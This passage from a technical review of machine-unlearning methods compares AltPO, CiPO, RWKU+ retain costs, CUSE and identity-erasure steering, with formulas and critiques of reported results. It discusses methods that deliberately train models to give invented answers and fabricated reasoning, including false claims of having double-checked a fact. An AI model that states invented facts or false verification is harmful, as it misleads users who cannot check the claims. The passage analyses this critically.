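L = −Σ ln p( next word of ã | q, earlier words of ã )

where q is the question and ã the invented answer. Some versions train on whole false passages and drop the question.

Suppose a model completes "Stephen King was born in" with "Portland", the true answer, with probability 0.9, and with "Beijing", the invented answer, with probability 0.001. The loss on "Beijing" is 6.91. Raising its probability to 0.95 lowers the loss to 0.05 and leaves at most 0.05 for "Portland", because the probabilities sum to one. But the loss depends only on the probability of "Beijing" in this sentence, so the model may still name King when asked which famous novelist comes from Portland.

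Preference training uses both answers. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. The invented answer ã serves as the better response and the true answer a as the worse one:

L = −(2/β) · ln σ( β · ln[ p(ã|q) / p₀(ã|q) ] − β · ln[ p(a|q) / p₀(a|q) ] )

Here p₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the squeezing function from CLReg, and β controls how soon the loss levels off.

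Both ratios start at one, which gives a loss of 13.9 when β is 0.1. If training raises the log probability of the invented answer by 5 and lowers that of the true answer by 15, the gap between the two log ratios is 20 and the loss falls to 2.5. The push to widen the gap is then about a quarter as strong as it was at the start, whereas gradient ascent does not weaken in this way. Removing the invented answer from the formula leaves NPO, the bounded variant of gradient ascent from the last section.

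The loss depends only on the gap, so it would also be 2.5 if the invented answer's log probability fell by 5 and the true answer's fell by 25, although the model would then be less likely to give the invented answer than before training.

### AltPO: several false answers to one question

Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, average the preference loss over several invented answers and add a retain loss. Their method, AltPO, minimises

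L = average over ã of L_DPO(ã, a) + w · (cross-entropy on retained answers)

The invented answers come from the original model, which is given a question with its true answer and asked for another version with plausible changes to the facts. Usually five versions are sampled. For example, one of TOFU's fictitious authors has a civil engineer for a father and an unemployed mother. In the five invented answers, her father is a florist, a chef, a dentist or an audiologist. Two of the answers are identical, so sampling does not guarantee variety.

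The table shows what each part of the loss contributes when Llama2-7b is trained to forget a tenth of the authors. Forget quality is the p-value from a test of whether the unlearned and retrained models differ in how strongly they favour true answers over altered ones. Mekala and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as success, though a high p-value only means the test found no clear difference. The last column is the share of responses about forgotten authors that a judge model rated as sensible and consistent with the question.

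| Forget loss | Forget quality | Sensible responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 100% |
| Cross-entropy on invented answers | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 87% |
| Preference loss, invented answers only | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 95% |
| Preference loss, true answers only (NPO) | 0.68 | 52% |
| Preference loss, refusal over true answer | 0.37 | 65% |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 88% |

Invented answers alone produced almost no forgetting by this test, whichever loss delivered them. Pushing down the true answers did most of the forgetting, and the invented answers kept the responses readable. (The last column is rough, since the paper's main comparison gives NPO 20% on the same measure.)

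Forget quality also depended on the number of invented answers. It was 0.06 with one, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. The average probability that the model gave its own responses about forgotten authors fell from 0.87 with one to 0.78 with five and 0.65 with ten. The retrained model's was 0.89, so one invented answer came closest to its confidence, although five gave the best forget quality. Mekala and colleagues want low confidence so that a filter can withhold doubtful answers. Their choice resembles the one between one replacement name and twenty.

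The original model could leak part of the true answer when it writes the falsehoods, because its prompt contains that answer. Invented answers from a version of Llama2 that was never trained on TOFU worked nearly as well, with a forget quality of 0.71.

The results were weaker on a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Forget quality was 0.51, but a second test gave a p-value of 0.00003, compared with 0.92 on Llama2. This test compares how garbled the unlearned and retrained models' responses are, so an observer could have told the smaller unlearned model from a retrained one by the quality of its text.

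### CiPO: false reasoning to support a false answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can reveal what the answer withholds. To test for this, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added written reasoning to TOFU's questions. They trained a model to give "I don't know" as its final answer while leaving its reasoning alone. When the model had to forget 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors, it scored 0.92 for forgetting in its answers and 0.08 in its reasoning.

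Li and colleagues designed CiPO to replace both. It works as follows:

1. The original model reads a question and its true answer, then writes a false answer that changes every fact and is no longer than the true one.
2. A second prompt presents the false answer as true and asks the model for short, confident reasoning that leads to it.
3. In a warm-up phase, the model trains on these false responses with cross-entropy, alongside a retain loss.
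4. The current model answers each forget question afresh. CiPO pairs this output with the invented response and trains the model to prefer the invention.
5. Each later round repeats step 4 with new outputs.

One question asks for the name of a male author born in Taipei on 15 April 1992. The true answer is Wei-Jun Chen, and the invented one is Shun-Lin Kao. The invented reasoning is written as if the model remembers Kao, double-checks the birth date and confirms it. Training on this text teaches the model to produce false claims of checking as well as false answers.

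After the warm-up, the full loss is

L = L_pref + α · (cross-entropy on invented responses) + ω · L_retain

L_pref = −ln σ( β · m(invented) − β · m(fresh) − γ )

where m is the average log probability per word of a response, including its reasoning, and γ is the margin by which the invented response should win. Averaging stops long reasoning from dominating the comparison. The preference loss, called SimPO, also leaves out the original model, which still contains the fact to be forgotten.

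Suppose β = 2 and γ = 0.5, and the log-probability per word averages −1.0 for the invented response and −0.3 for the fresh output. The loss is then 2.04. If training moves these averages to −0.4 and −1.2, the loss falls to 0.29. The cross-entropy term keeps training from lowering both averages.

Training on fresh outputs targets leaks in the form the model currently produces. But CiPO treats every fresh output as the worse response, whether or not it contains a leak. If the model already reproduces the invented response word for word, the gradients for the two responses cancel. If the model answers that it doesn't know, CiPO trains it away from that answer too.

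Li and colleagues justify the method with a causal diagram in which the forget set influences both the reasoning and the answer. Unlearning should remove both influences, so that the response depends only on the question. A deliberately false answer does not quite meet this condition, because it still depends on the true answer. A false birthplace rules out only one town among thousands, but a false answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the true answer to anyone who knows how the method works.

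### How well CiPO forgets

The table gives results for unlearning 10% of the R-TOFU authors from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. The first three scores run from 0 to 1, and the last column is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. R²MU applies RMU's random-vector loss to the model's reasoning. "Reasoned refusal" trains the model to reason hesitantly and conclude that it doesn't know.

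| Method | Utility | Forgetting in answers | Forgetting in reasoning | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 62% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | not given |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0% |
| Reasoned refusal | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0% |
| R²MU | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 57% |
| CiPO | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 59% |

CiPO has the best balance here, and it beat R²MU on all four measures when the model had to forget 1% or 5% of the authors. Li and colleagues say it completely removes knowledge from reasoning and answers. Scores near 0.5 don't establish that, but a perfect score would be the wrong goal. The DeepSeek model had a word-overlap score of 0.40 with the true answers before it had learned anything about these authors, presumably because answers repeat words from the question. The results include no retrained model, so the right score for CiPO is unknown.

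Maccoby and Wang (2026) describe a further problem with the reasoning score in *REDaCT*. The score matches each sentence of the true reasoning with the most similar sentence the model wrote, then rewards dissimilarity, so gibberish scores well and reasoning that harmlessly restates the question scores badly. In their tests, R²MU's output collapsed on at least 95% of the forget questions, in one case into a full stop repeated 1,000 times. R²MU's lead in the reasoning column may therefore partly reflect broken text. Maccoby and Wang did not test CiPO, but the score probably undervalues it, because CiPO's invented reasoning opens much like the true reasoning.

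The zeros for maths may come from the starting model rather than from unlearning. The starting model that Yoon and colleagues released scored 0% on the maths problems and 24% on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, before any unlearning. Li and colleagues noticed this and trained a better one, which they say they used throughout. Yet NPO and the refusal methods have almost exactly the same scores as the broken model. Training with these methods may have damaged the better model in the same way, but the maths and MMLU scores are too close to the broken model's to be good evidence that it did.

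CiPO's comparison also omits a simple baseline tested by Yoon and colleagues, who applied gradient ascent only to the reasoning and left the answers out of the loss. When the forget set was 1% of the authors, the average of utility and the two forgetting scores was 0.58 for gradient ascent and 0.59 for CiPO. At 10%, the averages were 0.45 and 0.55. The two experiments started from different models, so the comparison is rough, but CiPO's advantage seems to grow with the size of the forget set.

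Li and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn, testing on the 1% set, which covers two authors. After the warm-up alone, the model kept its utility but forgot almost nothing. Removing the preference loss weakened forgetting the most, and replacing fresh outputs with fixed ones also weakened it considerably. Removing either the warm-up or the cross-entropy term reduced both utility and forgetting in the answers.

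The warm-up result matches the AltPO ablation. Training on invented answers, even with a retain loss, barely removes the true ones.

In a second experiment, the model had to forget facts about real public figures. Li and colleagues chose 260 questions that the model had answered correctly twice and put half in the forget set. Accuracy fell from 80% to 32% on the forget set and rose from 79% to 81% on the retain set. A judge model scored how much the reasoning revealed on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.79 to 0.44. This score does not depend on word overlap, so the reasoning probably still contained a good deal of the knowledge.

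Unlearned models may reveal more forgotten information when their reasoning is cut short. Yoon and colleagues found that several gave forgotten answers again when forced to skip their reasoning or keep it to a sentence. Li and colleagues do not report this test for CiPO.

### Retain Cost

Ye and colleagues looked at what invented answers do to the rest of the model. They used RWKU, a benchmark with 200 famous people as its targets, and extended it with new measures under the name RWKU+. The first measure is

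Retain Cost = (accuracy lost on the retain set) / (accuracy lost on the forget set)

Gradient ascent lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy by 45.5 percentage points on the forget set and 12.8 on the retain set, or 0.28 points on the retain set for each point on the forget set. In the table, "refusal" and "false passage" are what the preference loss favours over the model's original output.

| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain Cost |
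|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.3% | 92.1% | n/a |
| Gradient ascent | 46.8% | 79.3% | 0.28 |
| NPO | 35.1% | 73.1% | 0.33 |
| Cross-entropy on refusals | 51.7% | 74.1% | 0.44 |
| Preference loss, refusal | 45.2% | 68.9% | 0.54 |
| AltPO | 28.1% | 52.8% | 0.61 |
| Preference loss, false passage | 36.8% | 41.0% | 0.92 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 62.4% | 53.2% | 1.30 |

Counterfactual tuning harmed what the model should keep more than what it should forget. On Mistral-7B, another language model, its cost was 1.60, compared with 0.71 for AltPO and 0.45 for gradient ascent. It also produced the least forgetting of any method on both models, as one would expect from the AltPO and CiPO ablations.

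The two preference-loss rows are the most informative comparison because they share a loss and differ in the text the model learns to favour. Replacing refusals with false passages raised the damage from 0.54 to 0.92. (The printed accuracies give 0.49 for refusals, which makes the difference slightly larger.) But the passages are longer than the refusals, so some of the damage may come from training on more text.

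A ratio measured at one stopping point can also mislead. AltPO forgot much more than gradient ascent did, and the last points of forgetting may do the most collateral damage. Gradient ascent might not keep its ratio of 0.28 if someone trained it until forget accuracy reached 28%. Ye and colleagues describe no retain loss for any of these methods, although the published version of AltPO has one.

Li and colleagues' results on real people suggest the opposite. By the same formula, CiPO's damage is slightly below zero, because retain accuracy rose a little, while gradient ascent's is 0.82. But only CiPO has a retain loss, and the description suggests that this loss used the same questions as the test, which would bias the comparison in CiPO's favor. The two papers therefore don't establish how much damage invented answers do when a retain loss protects other knowledge.

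### Do contradictory falsehoods cause the damage?

Ye and colleagues' first explanation is knowledge conflict. The conflict can be explicit; for example, one false passage may give Stephen King's birthplace as Beijing and another as Tokyo. It can also be implicit, when no two statements contradict each other directly but they cannot all be true. For example, changing King's father and grandfather independently could produce an impossible family.

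To look for conflict, they computed the gradient for each passage, which is the direction in which that passage would move the model's weights. They then took the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(g₁, g₂) = (g₁ · g₂) / ( ‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖ )

If a model had only two weights, one passage might have the gradient (3, 1) and another (−2, 1), which gives them a cosine similarity of −0.71. Separately, they would move the weights by distances of 3.2 and 2.2. Together they move the weights by (1, 2), a distance of 2.2, because the second passage cancels most of the first passage's effect on the first weight.

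Gradient similarity was negative for fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages, compared with nearly half the pairs of false ones. Ye and colleagues interpret this as severe conflict. But the similarities for false pairs centred on zero, and unrelated gradients would also produce this pattern, with about half the values slightly below zero. Training on the false passages could therefore change the model in unrelated directions rather than opposing ones.

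Their remedy is to make the false facts consistent with each other. They extract a person's birth date, birthplace, education and family relationships, and have a language model replace them with false ones. If the new birthplace is Beijing, for example, the country must be China. The language model then writes 500 passages from this false profile, and an automatic check discards any that don't match it. With these passages, the average similarity rose to 0.69 and negative pairs almost disappeared.

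Ye and colleagues also mixed consistent and unconstrained passages in different proportions. The last column below applies their formula to the accuracies they report, using the original model's accuracies of 92.3% and 92.1% as the baseline.

| Consistent passages | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.8% | 57.2% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 47.9% | 56.2% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 50.2% | 57.7% | 0.82 |
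| 75% | 52.5% | 61.6% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 50.9% | 63.4% | 0.69 |
| 100% | 37.6% | 56.6% | 0.65 |

They conclude that even a small share of conflicting passages spoils the result, because performance stagnates until all of them are gone. This is true of forget accuracy, which drops sharply only when none remain, but Retain Cost improves more gradually and makes most of its gain by the time 90% are gone. Removing the final tenth made the model forget more, but also lowered retain accuracy by almost seven points.

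Even with fully consistent facts, the cost is more than twice gradient ascent's 0.28. The improvement is also smaller than a comparison with the earlier figure of 1.30 would suggest, because counterfactual tuning without any consistent passages has a cost of 0.80 in this experiment. Something other than consistency, probably the training settings, accounts for the difference between 1.30 and 0.80. Every run used the same random seed, so gaps of a few hundredths are hard to interpret.

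AltPO's results count against the explanation based on conflicting answers. AltPO trains on up to five contradictory answers to the same question by design, yet its cost of 0.61 is the lowest of the methods that use invented answers and slightly below that of the consistent passages. In Mekala and colleagues' own tests, utility stayed between 0.62 and 0.63 as the number of invented answers rose from one to ten. Conflict may do some harm to plain counterfactual tuning, which has no other way to weaken the true answer, but it can't be the main reason that AltPO has a higher cost than gradient ascent.

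The two papers' recommendations also conflict. Mekala and colleagues recommend falsehoods that contradict one another, so that the model never becomes confident in any one of them, whereas Ye and colleagues recommend consistent falsehoods. Training on consistent falsehoods would presumably lead the model to state a coherent false biography confidently.

Consistency also takes extra work, because a language model has to write and rewrite hundreds of passages for each person. The training itself is not much slower, at about 10 minutes per person for plain counterfactual tuning and about 8 for gradient ascent. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their checks cover structured facts such as birthplaces, and that contradictions in ordinary prose are much harder to find.

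### Does the habit of inventing spread?

The second explanation is hallucination spillover. Training a model to state falsehoods about one person might teach it to invent things about everyone else, much as training on refusals can make it refuse harmless questions. Ye and colleagues define spillover as a rise in the probability of a wrong answer outside the forget set. That definition alone doesn't distinguish invention from ordinary forgetting, since a model that has lost a fact also gives wrong answers.

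They measure it with HaluEval, a collection of texts with and without made-up content, and compute

Hallucination Cost = (drop in the HaluEval score) / (accuracy lost on the forget set)

The costs below are recomputed from the differences printed in their tables. A negative cost means that the score improved.

| Method | Llama-3-8B score | Cost | Mistral-7B score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | n/a | 0.819 | n/a |
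| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.11 | 0.772 | 0.09 |
| Cross-entropy on refusals | 0.851 | −0.35 | 0.764 | 0.11 |
| Preference loss, refusal | 0.918 | −0.44 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.566 | 0.49 |
| Preference loss, false passage | 0.449 | 0.47 | 0.335 | 0.97 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 1.09 | 0.706 | 0.77 |

Two of these ratios differ from the published ones. For counterfactual tuning on Llama-3-8B, Ye and colleagues report 1.235, but a drop of 0.326 divided by 0.299 is 1.09. For the preference loss with false passages, they report 0.499, but the same calculation gives 0.47. The corrections do not change the ranking.

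However, dividing by the amount forgotten affects the comparison. On Mistral-7B, counterfactual tuning lowered the score by 0.113, almost the same as the 0.104 drop from the preference loss with refusals. Counterfactual tuning has a much larger drop per unit forgotten because it forgot less. AltPO and the preference loss with false passages had large drops on both models, so they are better evidence of spillover.

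It is less clear what the score measures. In the standard test, from *HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a model is given a response and must answer whether it contains a hallucination. Recognising a falsehood in someone else's text is a different skill from not inventing one. In the part of HaluEval that uses general questions, 977 of 5,000 responses contain hallucinations, so a model that always answers "no" would score about 80% and one that always answers "yes" about 20%. Llama 2 scored 20.5% on this part in the original tests.

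Ye and colleagues call their score a "non-hallucination rate" but do not explain how they calculate it. If they used the standard test, a drop from 0.71 to 0.38 could mean the model had started to answer "yes" more often. They say the rise for refusal-trained models may be an artefact of how HaluEval treats refusals. A better test would be to ask unlearned models about unrelated people and count how often they invent an answer.

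Spillover is still plausible. Mekala and colleagues attribute an earlier method's poor results on RWKU to it, saying that the method's preference loss encouraged the model to invent answers about people outside the forget set. They added AltPO's retain loss to prevent this, and their model kept its full utility on TOFU. Nobody seems to have measured hallucination in AltPO with its retain loss, and Ye and colleagues do not give a HaluEval score for their consistent passages.

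### Inventing an answer or declining to give one

Training on invented answers gives developers control over what replaces the true answer. Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify a replacement, and on TOFU, NPO often produced gibberish. Models also make up answers when they are trained without any falsehoods. In Maccoby and Wang's experiments, after three gradient-based methods had removed 5% or 10% of the authors, more than 92% of the responses that revealed nothing were fabrications. If the model will make something up anyway, choosing the falsehood in advance at least lets someone check that it is harmless.

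A model retrained without the data may also make up an answer. Yoon and colleagues, in a position paper, regard requiring a model to abstain as a separate policy choice that goes beyond removing the data's influence. By that standard, a false answer is not evidence that unlearning has failed, although retraining would not teach the model to favour one particular false answer.

Li and colleagues also argue that consistent refusals about one author harm privacy by revealing whose data was removed, much like the Streisand effect. This makes sense, although the paper they cite for it is about jailbreaks, not unlearning. An invented answer hides the deletion better, but only from people who don't know the true answer. If a model said Stephen King was born in Beijing, anyone who knew his birthplace would notice the error.

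*Unlearners Can Lie* takes the opposite view and counts fabricated substitutes as dishonest, because they mislead users more than an admission of ignorance does. But refusals can also hide remaining knowledge. In the paper's experiments, a model trained to say "I don't know" still did well on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology.

The better response depends partly on who will read it. A false occupation for a fictitious author harms nobody. When the question is about a private individual, a refusal may reveal that they asked for deletion. But an invented answer could attach a false employer or criminal record to their name, and most readers could not check it. Ye and colleagues also argue that over-refusal is easier to repair than a general tendency to invent answers, because further training on unrelated questions can partly correct over-refusal.

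## Limiting forgetting to the parts that reveal the target

Suppose a model captions a photograph "Maria Alvarez in a red coat, waiting for a tram". If Maria asks the developer to make the model forget her, the model must stop producing her name, but it can still mention the coat and the tram. Gradient ascent, preference training and training on an invented answer all apply one loss to the whole caption, so they also change the model's prediction of "coat".

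Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Guided Key-Token Regularization for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, show how unlearning can remove the wrong words. They used gradient ascent on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to remove the fact that a person in a photograph was born in Copenhagen. The model lost the ordinary words around the fact and wrote fragments such as "This am", but it still tended to predict "C" and "open", the word pieces that begin the city's name.

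Their own method resembles name replacement but swaps photographs instead of names. They ask the original model the same question about photographs of unrelated people and average its predictions. The average hardly differs from the original prediction at "was born in", but at the city no single answer stands out. They then train with gradient ascent plus a KL loss that pulls the model's predictions toward this average.

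Cai and colleagues tested their method on MLLMU-Bench, a set of fictitious people with portraits and profiles. Accuracy on questions about the forgotten people fell to 30%, close to the 25% that LLaVA scored before it had learned the profiles. Gradient ascent reached 25%, but it also cut the word overlap between the model's answers about other people and the correct answers from 50% to 21%. Cai and colleagues' method kept this overlap higher than the three other methods tested.

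### Finding the words that carry the fact

*Learning What to Forget* (2026) reports that knowing exactly which words reveal the fact to be forgotten substantially improves the trade-off between forgetting and retaining. In practice, labels for these words are expensive or unavailable, so researchers estimate them.

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, mask every noun in a question about a fictitious author and measure how much the log-probability of each word in the answer changes. They score each word by a weighted average of this change (70%) and the entropy of the model's prediction (30%), then apply the forget loss only to the top-scoring fifth of words. With NPO on Llama-2-7B, this raised a score for how well the model reproduced retained answers from 0.47 to 0.66 and lowered the same score for forgotten answers from 0.21 to 0.08. The gains were much smaller for hazardous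 knowledge, where accuracy on biology questions fell from 34.7% to 32.8%.

Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, use entropy without altering the input, reasoning that informative words are harder to predict. But a firmly memorised fact is easy for the model to predict, so its entropy is low. Wu and Zhou use masking to catch such facts.

### How CUSE weights each word

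Ding and colleagues apply the masking idea to images as well as text. Their method, CUSE, trains on a photograph of the target in five steps:

1. The current model answers a question about the photograph.
2. The method builds an altered input with a different face and a different name, but the same hair, clothes and background.
3. The frozen original model computes the probability of each word in the answer twice, once for the real input and once for the altered one.
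4. The method turns the fall in each word's log-probability into a weight.
5. The frozen original model, now with instructions to withhold information about the target, supplies a prediction at each word for the student to match.

The weights come from

fall = ln p(word | real input) − ln p(word | altered input)

weight before scaling = 1 + γ · (fall / ρ, limited to the range 0 to 1)

where ρ is the fall at which a word counts as fully sensitive and γ sets how much extra weight it then receives. Dividing by the average weight in the response keeps the overall size of the loss unchanged. Here is an invented example with ρ = 2 and γ = 3:

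| Word | Fall | Limited ratio | Weight before scaling | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.19 |
| waiting | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| coat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |
| tram | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.55 |

A fall of 4 means the real input makes "Maria" about 55 times as likely as the altered input does. "Tram" became more likely after the alteration, so CUSE treats it as having no sensitivity.

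The full loss is

L = Σ_forget weight · KL( original, told to withhold ‖ student ) + λ · Σ_retain KL( original, given the right answer ‖ student )

averaged over the words of responses that the student has just written. In most earlier methods that alter an input, the prediction on the altered input is the reference. In CUSE it sets only the weights. The teacher sees the real photograph, along with an instruction not to confirm, infer, deny or replace anything in the person's profile, and a sample refusal that it must treat as the only allowed answer.

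The target at "coat" is therefore whatever this refusing teacher would write after "in a red". A low weight makes the student follow the teacher less closely there, but doesn't train it to keep describing the coat. In the experiments γ was 2, so a fully sensitive word counted three times as much as an insensitive one. Ding and colleagues estimate that about 20% of words are highly sensitive. If those words get the full weight and the others get the minimum, the others still carry 57% of the total weight.

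The weights can also miss part of a name. Once a model has written "Copen", it will predict "hagen" next whoever is in the photograph, so the fall in that piece's probability is close to zero. Ding and colleagues accept this and describe the score as a local signal, not a full account of which words reveal the target.

Setting ρ to the 75th percentile of the positive falls in each batch causes another problem, because a quarter of the words with positive falls then get full weight even if every fall in the batch is tiny. For questions about photographs, the experiments also used portraits of other people with the same attributes. If the clothes in such a portrait differ, "coat" will look sensitive too.

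### What CUSE forgot and kept

The table shows results for LLaVA on MLLMU-Bench when the model must forget 5% of the people. Word overlap measures how closely the wording of the model's free-form answers matches the correct answers. ASRU, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, steers the model toward refusing and then refines its behaviour with reinforcement learning. The last three rows each show CUSE with one part changed.

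| Method | Multiple choice, forgotten | Multiple choice, retained | Word overlap, forgotten | Word overlap, retained | Fill in the blank, forgotten | Fill in the blank, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.2% | 60.7% | 0.645 | 0.584 | 54% | 55.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 38.4% | 37.4% | 0.427 | 0.356 | 24% | 38.9% |
| NPO | 33.6% | 43.6% | 0.364 | 0.462 | 26% | 43.7% |
| ASRU | 30.4% | 50.6% | 0.358 | 0.513 | 16% | 48.6% |
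| CUSE | 11.2% | 60.5% | 0.129 | 0.554 | 10% | 55.9% |
| Fixed responses | 57.0% | 60.3% | 0.372 | 0.539 | 48% | 52.8% |
| Equal weights | 24.0% | 59.7% | 0.192 | 0.548 | 18% | 53.6% |
| Random weights | 28.0% | 58.7% | 0.227 | 0.527 | 22% | 54.3% |

CUSE forgot far more than the earlier methods and left retained knowledge almost untouched. It did similarly well on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL, and with 10% or 15% of the people to forget. (The abstract says that CUSE reduces word overlap on forgotten people by 33.6%, but the tables imply 64% for LLaVA and 53% for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with ASRU.)

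However, 11.2% is well below the 25% that LLaVA scored in Cai and colleagues' tests before it had learned the profiles. A model retrained without the forgotten people would presumably also score about 25%. CUSE probably scores lower because the model often refuses to choose an answer, as its teacher's instructions require. In one published example, it is asked about a biologist's profession, and it apologises and says it cannot provide the information.

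Training on the model's own current responses contributed most to forgetting. With fixed responses, multiple-choice accuracy on the people the model was meant to forget hardly changed. CiPO's ablation had a similar result.

The sensitivity weights also helped, cutting multiple-choice accuracy on forgotten people from 24.0% to 11.2%. The fill-in-the-blank scores for these people are all multiples of 2%, which suggests the test has about 50 questions, so the improvement there is roughly four questions.

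The weights were meant to protect harmless content, but they had only a small effect on multiple-choice accuracy for retained people, which was 60.5% with them and 59.7% without. These questions are about other people, so they don't test whether the model still describes Maria's coat. Ding and colleagues added questions about general visual attributes, and CUSE had the best accuracy on them, at 62.3% for LLaVA and 64.9% for Qwen2.5-VL. But the ablation doesn't include this measure, so the paper doesn't show that the weights, rather than the retain loss, preserved the visual descriptions.

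The second benchmark, CoVUBench, tests how well a model forgets copyrighted visual concepts. Its main forgetting score is the share of a concept's keywords missing from the model's answers. CUSE scored 99.2% on LLaVA and 99.8% on Qwen3-VL-4B, compared with 91.3% and 89.8% for ASRU. On LLaVA, CUSE's accuracy on detailed facts about retained concepts was 97.0%, compared with 97.7% for the original model, and general ability fell from 78.5% to 78.3%. However, a model that refused every question about the forgotten concepts would also get a near-perfect forgetting score, and none of the six measures tests what a model can still say about the rest of the picture.

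Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting*, built a benchmark for a related problem, in which the model has to forget one fact about a person, such as their school, and keep the others. They point out that standard benchmarks don't test this because they delete whole profiles. At best, their method answered 4% of fill-in-the-blank questions about deleted facts, compared with 20% for the strongest rival. It answered 17.8% of the questions about facts it was supposed to keep, compared with 14.8% for the rival. Even 17.8% is low, so separating two facts about one person seems harder than separating two people.

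### Editing only what points toward the target

Lin and colleagues' method edits a model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights. Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*, do the same for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which generates images from text prompts. They want the model to stop drawing Barack Obama, for example, but still draw Joe Biden.

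The model first turns each word of a prompt into a vector. Shivam and colleagues pass these vectors through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compare the average features for prompts that name Obama with those for prompts that don't. The 48 features that best separate the two groups define a unit vector d at each position in the prompt.

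When someone enters a new prompt, the method edits each word's features z:

α = max( (z − μ) · d, 0 )

z′ = z − s · α · d

Here μ is the average for prompts that don't name the target, so α measures how far the word points toward Obama. The strength s lies between 0 and 1. If the component along d is 3, s = 0.5 reduces it to 1.5 and s = 1 reduces it to 0. A component of −1 already points away from Obama, so the method doesn't change it.

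Some earlier methods subtract the same amount everywhere. Subtracting 4 from both components would give −1 and −5, which overshoots on the first word and needlessly distorts the second. The projection can't overshoot along this direction, but it can still alter words that have little to do with the target, since an ordinary word may have a small component in the Obama direction.

The edit also responds to some descriptions that omit the name. For Elon Musk, "CEO of Tesla" produced 63% of the signal that his name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55%.

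Counterfactual Feature Steering suppresses the model's knowledge of what Obama looks like but doesn't remove it from the weights, which stay unchanged. Anyone who runs the model without the edit can still draw him. Shivam and colleagues intend the method for companies that host a model and control how it runs, and say it can't resist tampering by someone who controls the code. But a company can switch the edit on or off for each person, and the edit adds no measurable time to drawing a picture.

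### How neighbouring identities fare

Shivam and colleagues erased eight celebrities, one at a time, and chose four neighbours for each. Obama's were Biden, Donald Trump, Narendra Modi and Abraham Lincoln. They also used nine generic prompts, such as "man in black suit".

The first two columns of the table show how much worse the pictures matched their prompts with each method at full strength, as measured by a separate model, CLIP. The third column is the erasure of the target minus the damage to other prompts, with each adjustable baseline at its best strength. The face score is a similar difference measured with face recognition, but it counts only neighbours as collateral damage. ESD and UCE change the image model's weights, and the other methods intervene while it runs.

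| Method | Target erased | Others damaged | Net score | Face score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Feature Steering | 0.306 | 0.011 | 0.296 | 0.636 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.479 | 0.447 | 0.279 | −0.077 |
| ESD | 0.394 | 0.132 | 0.262 | 0.138 |
| SAeUron | 0.450 | 0.255 | 0.233 | 0.300 |
| UCE | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.198 | 0.543 |
| One-Step | 0.438 | 0.337 | 0.106 | 0.136 |
| SLD | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 0.093 |

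Four of the six baselines erased the target more thoroughly than the new method, but they did 12 to 41 times as much damage to other prompts. At its best strength, Concept Steerers has a net score almost as good as the new method's. The new method leads by much more on faces, where only UCE comes close. It had a slight advantage there because Shivam and colleagues tuned it on Elon Musk, one of the eight test celebrities.

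The net score is a weak test of what happens to neighbours, because it averages them with the generic prompts. In a further experiment, applying the same projection directly to the model's vectors, without the sparse autoencoder, gave a slightly better net score (0.391 instead of 0.381) but changed the neighbours' faces more. Their similarity to the unedited versions was 0.722, compared with 0.848 when the autoencoder was used. The autoencoder does seem to protect neighbours, which the net score doesn't reflect.

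In the main face test, similarity to the unedited picture averaged 0.160 for targets and 0.760 for neighbours. For comparison, the unedited model's pictures of one celebrity, generated from three differently worded prompts, had similarities between about 0.15 and 0.66. The edit therefore changed a neighbour's face less than rewording the prompt typically would. But the face detector found no face in 21% of the edited target pictures, so the edit may have spoiled some faces instead of replacing them with strangers' faces.

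Neighbours are most at risk when the model represents them similarly to the target. The directions for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi overlap more than those for most pairs, and Shivam and colleagues warn that erasing one may still affect the other.

Two other papers also try to spare neighbours. In example pictures from *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), removing Bruce Lee degrades Marilyn Monroe and Tom Cruise less than it does under an earlier method, though each example uses one prompt template and one random seed. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) sets a harder test by asking for the target and another celebrity in the same picture. Most earlier methods either altered the whole picture or failed to remove the target. The new method removed the target more reliably than the two best earlier methods, although one of them sometimes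 preserved the other person slightly better.

### Swapping the object in a caption

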